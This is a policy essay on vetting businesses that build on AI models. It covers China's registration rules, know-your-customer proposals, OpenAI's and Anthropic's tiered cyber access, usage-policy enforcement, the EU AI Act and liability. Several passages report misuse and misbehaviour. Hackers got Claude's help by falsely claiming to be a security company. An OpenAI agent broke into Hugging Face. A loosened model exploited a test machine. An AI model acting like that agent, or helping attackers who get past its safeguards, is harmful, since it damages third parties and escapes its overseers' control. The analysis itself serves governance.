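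The technical and citizenship requirements transfer poorly to businesses that customise AI models. The state has to choose between applicants for a radio frequency because two stations using it in the same town would interfere with each other, whereas one AI homework tutor does not stop another from operating. British law also licenses some television services delivered by cable, satellite or the internet, so scarce frequencies are not the only reason governments have given for licensing broadcasters. The other reasons concern the medium's power over its audience, and they lead directly to objections about free expression.

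### China's registration of AI services

China comes closest to requiring permission from deployers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, anyone who offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the authorities. The measures exempt services that the public in China cannot use, such as a company's internal tools.

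In practice the authorities run two procedures. A company with its own model files it through its provincial internet regulator, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, makes the final decision. A company whose app calls an already filed model through an API completes a simpler registration with the provincial regulator. A Chinese version of the tutor firm would normally register and would have to show users its model's name and filing number.

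Filing a model involves substantial testing. Under a 2024 technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, a company should check samples of its training data and prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values", including threats to state power. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial wrongdoing. Registration relies heavily on the tests already done on the underlying model. Provincial offices set their own paperwork, which commonly covers the service, its safeguards and its right to use the model.

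By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps or functions, and both totals have grown since. The number of registrations looks small for a country with so many software companies, but firms that build only internal tools need not register, and others may not have done so. It is hard to judge from these totals how strict the examination is, because they don't include the number of applicants who failed.

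A service that must file or register cannot lawfully launch until it has done so. Under Article 21, the authorities can warn the company, order corrections and, in serious cases or if the company refuses to comply, suspend the service. Other laws add further penalties.

China's scheme shows that a state can put deployers who use somebody else's model through a separate and lighter procedure. But it mainly examines what a service produces and how the company controls it, rather than whether, say, the tutor's founders once defrauded their investors, so it is a weak precedent for a fitness test. Its political content rules also make it an awkward example for supporters of a test in democracies, who would have to show that they could keep the procedure without the censorship.

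### Making companies vet their customers

Governments often require private companies to check the people they serve. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks, which must keep records and act against illicit payments. Several proposals would give companies in the AI supply chain similar duties, but most would not affect the tutor firm.

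Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) proposed licences for the developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Businesses building applications would mostly answer to existing law. The paper also proposed a know-your-customer duty, especially for sensitive uses, for whichever company deals directly with the customer, whether that is the model's developer, the cloud company or the maker of an application. A firm building an AI tutor would need no licence, but its supplier would have to know who it was. Microsoft had an interest in this design, since it sells cloud services and could afford the compliance work more easily than a small rival.

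*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power identify customers whose use passed a threshold meant to capture the training of frontier models, keep records, and report those who matched a high-risk profile set by the US government. Egan and Heim preferred this to controls on chip sales because a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip. The same reasoning applies to access through an API. But their proposal covers computing power used to develop models, not to run them, so it would not apply to the tutor firm, which trains no models.

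Heim and colleagues went further and suggested that computing companies could check whether an AI system had any licence the law required and refuse to run it if it did not. Their definition of a computing company excluded services that offer ready-made models, but they noted that the same functions could help a government that wanted to regulate those services too.

Their suggestion offers a way to divide the work of a fitness test. A public body, or an independent assessor it had approved, would judge the tutor firm and issue a licence. The provider, cloud company or reseller would only have to check that the licence was valid before switching on access, much as a pharmacist checks a prescription without examining the patient. The provider would no longer have to judge the character of its own customers and possible competitors. The tutor firm would need only one licence, whichever model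 it used. If it lost that licence, it would lose access through every participating company at once, though it could still run an open-weight model on its own computers.

The US Commerce Department came close to imposing a narrower duty in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and find out who ultimately owned them (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large AI models, including those who came through resellers. The government could then have made a cloud company close an account or refuse to open one. A British tutoring firm that rented American servers would have had to identify itself, but not to show that it was competent to teach children.

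Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024. The department did not issue one by then, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for reports on training runs. The identity checks came from a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation removed only part of the proposal's basis, but no final rule appears to have followed.

### Who supports vetting deployers

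The many people who have called for AI licensing have usually meant licences for the companies that train models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate committee in May 2023 that an agency license models above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, OpenAI would need a licence but the tutor firm would not.

Some proposals reach further down the supply chain. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A firm that adapted a model for such a use might need a licence, depending on how Congress defined "developing". *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, argued that high-risk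 systems should be treated as unlawful until their developers show that they are fair, accurate and lawful. Like a fitness test, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, but it would assess the system more than the people behind it.

The US PIRG Education Fund comes closer to asking providers to vet the deployers themselves. RJ Cross wants providers to keep a list of children's products, but this would only require them to ask a question at sign-up and have someone follow up on the answers. They would not have to establish that a toymaker is honest and solvent.

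Few people argue for a full fitness test for every deployer. Anyone who does has to take the procedures from finance and broadcasting, and the reasons from general arguments about when lawsuits fail. Those reasons are most persuasive for a limited group of products, such as tutors and toys for children. They are much weaker when the customer is a business that can read its own contract, notice a fault and afford a lawyer.

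## The case for vetting only access to dangerous capabilities

Supporters of the middle position would let the homework-tutor firm start work on the day it signed up. They would check a customer closely only if it wanted a model with unusually dangerous abilities, or a version with looser safeguards than other customers get.

Some dangerous requests look the same whoever sends them. A hospital's security team might ask a model for code that breaks into a server through a known flaw, to check whether the hospital's own server is vulnerable, and an extortion gang might ask for the same code to attack the hospital. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't tell the provider which of them sent it, so the provider has to find out who is asking and whether the server's owner has agreed. By contrast, a provider could often see the harm done by a tutor by reading its conversations. Few customers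 need code for breaking into servers, so a provider can also spend longer on each application than if every business had to apply.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposes first testing whether a model could help somebody cause severe harm. If it could, the developer would combine several defences: training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, protecting it from theft, and restricting its dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. Vetting has one advantage over trained refusals, because people who can't reach a capability can't practise tricking the model into using it. But the paper concerns harms large enough to damage humanity, so its argument doesn't cover minor harms, such as an AI tutor's mistakes with fractions.

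### What OpenAI's tiers unlock

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme as a pilot in February 2026. It expected many models with hacking skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its best models first. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives the scheme's main principle: "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting".

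OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how approval changed what the models would do. The company asked for code to exploit a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help detect the flaw. The version for approved customers wrote the code but refused to run it against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, ran the attack and took control of a test machine.

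OpenAI renamed and rearranged the levels in August. By the end of November they worked like this:

| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with all their safeguards, for work such as reviewing and repairing code |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, for work such as analysing malware |
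| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, for authorised attacks and research into flaws |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers, with a separate approval | The newest specialised model, released on 5 November |

The steps between these levels are very uneven. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests in tests, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

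Blue made so little difference because it removes only the filters around the model, and the model's own training still leads it to refuse. The test also covered only the riskiest work, so it understates how useful Blue is to a team analysing malware. Even so, OpenAI takes most of the risk when it admits a customer to Red.

As its models have improved, OpenAI has also raised the level of access a customer needs to loosen their safeguards. Blue access is enough for GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol requires Red.

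Greater capability does not always lead to vetting, though. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability at which OpenAI (2026) says a model with the right tools can find previously unknown security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed the model after it reached that level in testing. OpenAI then released Astra broadly, with standard safeguards, and kept vetting for customers who want those safeguards loosened. The arrangement therefore depends on the safeguards, because OpenAI's checks on customers in Daybreak Red would not stop a criminal who got round the safeguards on an ordinary account.

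### What an applicant must show

A business may have to describe its organisation, its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. OpenAI then considers the business's identity, the risks, the intended use and the business's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion has little to do with trustworthiness, and an honest two-person consultancy might do worse on it than a large security company. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

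Approved customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI requires legal attestations as well as identity checks. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. This makes it harder for criminals to avoid the checks by stealing an approved account.

These checks go further than OpenAI's ordinary API verification, because somebody has to consider the applicant's skills and plans. But refused applicants had even less recourse than under ordinary verification, since in August 2026, according to OpenAI, they could not retry or appeal. That month the company also apologised to some individual Blue users whose access it had removed after correcting a fault in its verification process. They had to apply again, with no promise of regaining access.

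Approval relies on a prediction of how a customer will behave, so OpenAI also wants to see what customers do afterwards. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned of limits on uses it would see less of. These were use under zero data retention, where the provider does not keep a customer's traffic, and use through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know much about the user or the purpose of a request.

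OpenAI has since partly relaxed both limits. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has offered GPT-5.6 Cyber to eligible customers since 12 August, according to its *Daybreak Red*. Customers with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber if they first set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing and send their requests from approved internet addresses.

Ordinary Daybreak approval doesn't cover deployers. OpenAI forbids approved customers to build the access into products for their own customers, so it mostly vets security teams that use the model themselves. A company that wants to sell such a product must join a separate partner programme. According to OpenAI, the company submits a form, discusses its plans with OpenAI if they look suitable, and then builds and validates the product with help from OpenAI's engineers.

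Members include Cisco, CrowdStrike and the consultancy Accenture. They keep control of the model and do not give their customers direct access to it, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). This is much closer to vetting deployers, since OpenAI examines both the business and what it is building. It resembles the pre-launch review that OpenAI dropped in 2022, but with much more work on each product. OpenAI can do that for a few dozen security companies but would struggle to do it for every firm with a chatbot.

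### Choosing the defenders

Anthropic began with a much shorter list. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the company also gave access to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

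OpenAI set out its alternative a week later. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and said it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

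OpenAI would still decide who got access, but it promised to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. That describes Blue fairly well, but not Red, which individuals cannot apply for, or GPT-6 Cyber, which needs a further approval.

Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would harm the most people, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million. Apple and Microsoft are also unlikely to use a model to steal from hospitals. But a small hospital would have to wait for its software suppliers to fix any flaws they found.

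By June, Anthropic was also putting forward much of OpenAI's argument. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Limiting access to a short list of organisations could therefore give defenders a head start in repairing software, but it could not keep the capability away from attackers for long.

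Anthropic replaced the list with three tiers in October, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and customers who want more access apply for Defense, Red Team or Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access. Anthropic says independent researchers can now apply for Defense Access, which includes the newer Mythos 5.2. The two companies now have fairly similar schemes.

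They still differ in how they treat products built by other businesses. If a programmer uses a coding tool that runs on Claude, and the toolmaker supports the scheme, the programmer can apply to Anthropic through a link from the toolmaker, and Anthropic vets the programmer directly. This works for professionals who can explain what they do, but not for a young child using an AI toy, who cannot fill in an application.

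### Biology and the companies' safety frameworks

Providers have made similar arrangements for biology, where the same knowledge can help both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described a special access programme that would give vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of the model. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, it also allowed for exemptions from some of its filters for vetted users.

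The case for wide access is weaker in biology. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can send a repair to everyone within days, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. Far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens than with insecure software, and many of them work in institutions that already have biosafety officers who could vouch for them. A provider could reasonably keep a short list of approved users for biology even if it thought such a list was wrong for hacking.

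Several companies mention customer checks in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, includes trust-based access among the safeguards the company may use against malicious users. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed looser safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft mentioned releasing advanced models to trusted users first, and xAI said in its own framework that year that it might reserve some functions for trusted parties. These commitments allow a company to vet its customers but don't specify how thorough the vetting must be, and they apply to severe risks, not to ordinary products.

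Experts favoured customer checks before any of these schemes existed. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, published in 2023 by Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed people from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded. On average, they agreed with all fifty proposed practices, including know-your-customer screening before people could use powerful models. This is some evidence of broad support, though from a small group that the researchers had picked. It is less clear which policy the respondents supported, because a model that seemed powerful in 2023 would now be an ordinary choice for a homework tutor. Someone who agreed with the statement might today want checks on nearly every deployer, or only on those who want the latest hacking model.

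### How the US government came to influence access

In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use the most capable models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to leading models up to thirty days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the government's actions amounted to licensing in practice.

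Anthropic's experience was the strongest evidence for that view. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend all access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Both models returned in full on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

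For those few days in late June, Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 only to customers the government had accepted. A firm that had built its product on Fable 5 lost the model for almost three weeks, regardless of its record. Competitors could carry on, and on 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still suspended, OpenAI launched its partner programme for security companies, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported.

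Supporters of capability-based vetting might welcome a government role, since the state has intelligence about hostile groups that no company can match, but they would have more trouble defending the procedure. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. A company that wanted to become "trusted" had no published standard to meet.

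### Products that need no dangerous capability

FoloToy's bear held its sexual conversations using a model that any developer could buy access to. A counselling app could also do harm without special access, because an ordinary model can warmly agree with a user who has decided to stop taking medication. The danger in such products comes from who uses them and how much they trust the answers, which tests of the model's abilities cannot measure. Under the schemes above, a security tester with twenty years' experience has to explain their work to OpenAI, while the founders of the counselling app may need only an email address and a credit card.

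Supporters can reply that they are trying to prevent a different kind of harm. A criminal with a powerful hacking model could shut down hospitals in several countries at once, whereas a bad toy harms the children who own it, and consumer law already covers toys. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Trusted Access for Cyber narrow, but a poor one for having no check on the toy.

They could instead add a second trigger, so that a provider would also vet any customer that wanted a dangerous capability or planned a sensitive use, such as a product for young children or for people in a mental-health crisis. Microsoft's 2023 proposals came close to this. The tutor firm would then need approval, but a firm that sorts invoices still would not.

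The second trigger would be much harder to enforce. People have a good reason to apply for Daybreak Red, because without it the model refuses nearly all advanced hacking requests. A toymaker has no such reason to mention children, because the model already does everything the toy needs. Careless firms would write "general assistant" on the form and launch, so only careful firms would declare their plans and wait.

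A provider could give more businesses a reason to apply for vetting by making the ordinary model less useful for sensitive purposes. For instance, the model might stop a conversation when the user seems to be nine years old, unless the deployer had approval for a children's product. Toymakers would then have the same reason to apply as security testers. But the provider would have to guess ages from what people type, and would sometimes cut off an adult who spells badly or a child asking a library's assistant about opening hours.

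The reviewer's job would also change. Schemes that vet access to hacking capabilities mainly check who the applicant is and whether it has permission to test a system. A toymaker could have all its documents in order and still sell an unsafe bear, so somebody would also have to test the toy and examine how the company runs it. The middle position would then become a fitness test for a short list of uses, and its supporters would still have to agree on the list. A homework tutor for nine-year-olds is easy to classify, but a general chatbot that lonely teenagers have started to use as a counsellor is harder, because its system prompt may not mention counselling.

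## The case for open access and action on conduct

Advocates of open access would have providers let anyone build on a frontier model and then act on what the product does, so providers wouldn't need a list of sensitive uses. If lonely teenagers began to treat a general chatbot as a counsellor, the conversations would show it, whatever the company had written on a form.

Supporters of open access argue mainly that a firm's conduct is better evidence than its application, which describes a product that may not exist yet. Once the homework tutor has run for a month, there are thousands of real conversations to examine, along with parents' complaints and the firm's replies. How the founders handled the first serious complaint is probably better evidence of their attitude to child safety than a training certificate.

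Most new firms have no track record for an assessor to examine. The assessor can either pass nearly all of them, which makes vetting a formality, or refuse some on a hunch.

A check at sign-up also goes out of date as soon as the firm changes its product. Even honest, well-trained people write bad prompts, and somebody has to look at the product to find them, so supporters of fitness tests can't rely only on the people staying the same.

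Mistakes are also easier to correct when providers act on conduct. If an assessor refuses a good tutor, no child uses it and nobody learns what it would have done. A firm that a provider wrongly suspends can point to its logs and its satisfied customers. But this evidence comes from real users, so a provider can't act on a bad tutor until some child has had a bad conversation with it.

### Disagreement about who should enforce

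Supporters of open access disagree about what should happen once a business has access. Some want strict enforcement, with close monitoring, quick suspensions and large damages. Others object to anyone having the power to cut a business off.

People with very different aims support liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but criticises people who use it to argue against regulation. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, warns that lawsuits could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt".

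The objection to private gatekeepers is partly about legitimacy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that model developers write their usage policies without input from users or outsiders, and were not democratically chosen to do so. Developers also use these policies against rivals, and 16 of the 30 that Klyman compared banned customers from building a competing service.

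Anyone who rejects all gatekeepers should object as much to a provider that suspends a toymaker as to one that refuses it access at the start. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. But no provider monitors how such a model is used, so only regulators and courts can act. The case for judging firms by their conduct is much stronger when somebody can see that conduct and stop it quickly.

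### Usage policies and what providers enforce

A usage policy turns the provider's rules into contract terms. The deployer accepts them when it opens an account, and the provider can restrict or close the account if the deployer breaks them.

The rules vary widely. Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions in the 30 policies, as they stood in April 2024. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's contained 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, contained six. All 30 policies banned illegal content. Twenty-six mentioned misinformation, 21 mentioned harm to children or child sexual abuse material, and four mentioned content related to eating disorders. Klyman suggested that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

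Broad rules can also forbid useful products. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 model banned uses related to operating heavy machinery, and that ban could have covered a robotics company that used the model only to turn spoken instructions into commands.

Klyman expected businesses to follow usage policies more reliably than individuals because businesses fear legal trouble. This supports the case for open access, since most deployers are businesses. There was much less evidence that developers enforced their policies. Of 14 developers that took part in a transparency exercise, ten disclosed some details of enforcement, eight whether users could appeal enforcement decisions, and seven whether they gave reasons for them. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

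Providers find violations partly by monitoring API traffic. A classifier scores requests and replies. The provider can then add up the scores by account, because two hundred strange messages from one account may mean that somebody has built a product around them. Staff read a sample and decide what to do.

Human review matters because most deployers are honest. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100,000 deployers are doing serious harm, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 harmful deployers and 999 harmless ones. A provider that suspended every flagged account would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

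Monitoring can catch people who would lie on an application form. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the victims. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company, and they could have written the same on an application. But they had broken into a few of their targets before Anthropic stopped them.

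Providers can also miss what their own systems do. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to reporting cited in Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). The incident is only indirect evidence of how well providers can monitor customers, because no customer was involved, but a tutor that slowly makes children dependent on it would be harder to spot than a break-in.

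Some harm, such as a lending assistant's bias against one group, doesn't show up in individual conversations. Closer monitoring also means a model company may read what a nine-year-old typed about trouble at home. As Klyman notes, this could lead to privacy breaches if the company protects the data badly.

When a provider finds a problem, it can match its response to the fault. A firm that forgot to tell its AI tutor how to handle talk of self-harm might get a warning and two days to fix the prompt. A firm that had its tutor collect children's secrets for advertisers should lose access at once. How quickly a provider acts depends on when somebody notices the problem. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its tests.

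Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, proposed that AI developers fill the gaps in what they publish about enforcement with regular reports modelled on those of social media companies. Every developer would report the same indicators. Social media companies' experience also suggests that a law may be necessary. Voluntary reporting by the major platforms has declined steeply since 2021, whereas 19 platforms reported in the first round under the EU's Digital Services Act, and their figures included error rates.

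### Limits that a system prompt cannot remove

Providers can also build some protections into the model that apply to every deployer from the first day. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which lets deployers restrict or loosen many of the model's default behaviours but not turn it against its users. Whatever a deployer's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It must never produce sexual material involving children.

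If these limits held perfectly, the provider would have less need to know who was writing the prompt, but training only makes the model likely to respect them. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, that such protections may degrade as a user interacts with a model, and PIRG saw this in its toy tests. The limits also cover only gross abuses. They would stop an AI tutor from posing as a human teacher, but not from being so eager to please that it does all the child's homework.

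### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates products and conduct, and it doesn't ask whether a firm's founders are honest. Its duties depend on each company's role. In the tutor example they fall like this:

| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. For the most capable models, also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
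| A firm that retrains the model using more than a third of the original computing power | The model provider's duties, for the part it changed | As above |
| The tutor firm | Avoid manipulating children or exploiting their age in ways likely to cause significant harm | Since February 2025 |
| The tutor firm | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Since August 2026 |
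| The tutor firm, if the tutor is "high-risk" | Manage risks, test the system, keep technical records and register it before sale | From December 2027 |
| A school that uses a high-risk tutor | Follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight and monitor how it works | From December 2027 |

The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules in August 2026 but postponed them. The more consequential rules are "still ahead", according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

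The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results only steer what a pupil learns next. A tutor that marks worksheets and chooses the next lesson could therefore be high-risk, while one that only gives hints probably would not be. Even a high-risk tutor would not need a licence, because the firm would normally assess its own compliance.

The Act can also apply to customisation by system prompt, even though the rules for modified models focus on computing power. A business that repurposes a general chatbot in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of the system's provider. A school could do this with a single paragraph instructing an ordinary chatbot to grade final exams.

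The Act requires model providers to disclose their usage policies to the businesses that build on their models, but as Klyman points out, it doesn't require them to enforce those policies. Providers therefore have no general duty under the Act to supervise the tutor firm. Regulators have to supervise it, but they don't receive the API traffic.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies more narrowly, to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state. For a product built on somebody else's model, that will usually be the deployer.

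The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and it must publish the details. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Operators must report their crisis referrals to the state annually from July 2027.

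Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives a family some reason to sue even when the loss is hard to value. The sum alone would not pay for much of a lawyer's time, but the law also lets the winner recover legal fees.

This definition could well cover a teddy bear that remembers a child's secrets and calls itself a friend, but probably not a tutor that keeps to fractions. Operators effectively need the suicide procedure in place before they launch, but no official inspects it first. The extra duties for minors also depend on what the operator knows about its users' ages, so a careless company has a reason not to ask.

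Consumer law covers many products that these special rules miss. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Apitor, which makes programmable toy robots. Its app had let a Chinese company's software collect children's locations without parents' consent. The commission could act without having approved the toy or its maker. But the settlement suspended Apitor's $500,000 penalty because the company could not pay it.

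### Who would pay for the harm

Private lawsuits are meant to make bad conduct expensive, but it is often unclear who would have to pay. Axios lists the model's maker, the cloud company, the business that customised the model and the user as possible defendants. Ben Hayum, a researcher quoted by Eastland, says it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models so that they don't contribute to harm.

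Some courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their users. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that people can check the answers for themselves. By the same reasoning, the tutor firm could not escape responsibility by printing "AI can make mistakes" under every answer.

Most of the American debate is about whether the injured person should have to prove carelessness. Negligence law requires them to show that a company failed to take reasonable care in testing, releasing or monitoring its product. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), a reprinted article by the law professor Deven Desai, describes two versions of strict liability, one for abnormally dangerous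 activities such as blasting with dynamite and one for products that hurt their users.

The kind of strict liability that applies to dynamite does not fit an AI homework tutor well, because it excludes activities in common usage. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that under current law, courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

The EU has gone further on product liability, with a directive that treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for defects without proving carelessness. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, which would help a parent who has no access to the tutor's logs. The tutor firm would be liable as the manufacturer, and the model's provider might also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

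American lawmakers made several proposals in October 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Representative Lori Trahan drafted another that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

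The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is the most detailed text. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause catastrophic harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of property damage. It would exempt deployers, cloud companies and resellers from this liability, though other law would still apply to them. It would also void any contract that makes a customer cover the developer's costs.

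A bad AI tutor would not by itself kill a hundred people, but the bill also adds together deaths from the operation of all of one developer's models over twelve months. Deaths linked to a counselling app, a companion chatbot and a toy could therefore count towards the same total, even if the three businesses shared only a supplier.

### How liability could bring vetting back

A provider that has to pay for its customers' mistakes has a good reason to find out which customers are careless. Even if no law required vetting, it could ask the tutor firm for test results, charge it more or refuse to serve it. Negligence law could have a similar effect. Ramakrishnan explains that a provider that keeps its model on its own machines can monitor use, verify who is using certain capabilities and revoke a developer's access. If the provider did none of these things and a child was injured, the child's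 lawyer could argue that it had been negligent.

Providers can currently pass much of the cost to their customers. Klyman notes that Meta's Llama licences require users to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that caps on AI vendors' liability shift the remaining risk to deployers, and from them to consumers. The model bill would block such transfers for catastrophic harm. A provider could then protect itself mainly by making its model safer, limiting what deployers can do with it, or choosing its customers more carefully.

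The provider could also stop serving such customers. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned that strict liability might push AI companies to move into their customers' markets. If OpenAI must pay for harm caused by another company's AI tutor, it may prefer to sell its own, which it can control and earn more from. The five-person firm would then lose its supplier, which had become a competitor, even if the firm had never failed a test.

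*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would get protection from liability when customers misuse their models. This would remove a reason to vet customers, unless the certifiers required vetting.

People who favour liability because they dislike gatekeepers may therefore still end up with them. A provider worried about lawsuits could refuse the tutor firm without publishing a standard, giving reasons or offering an appeal.

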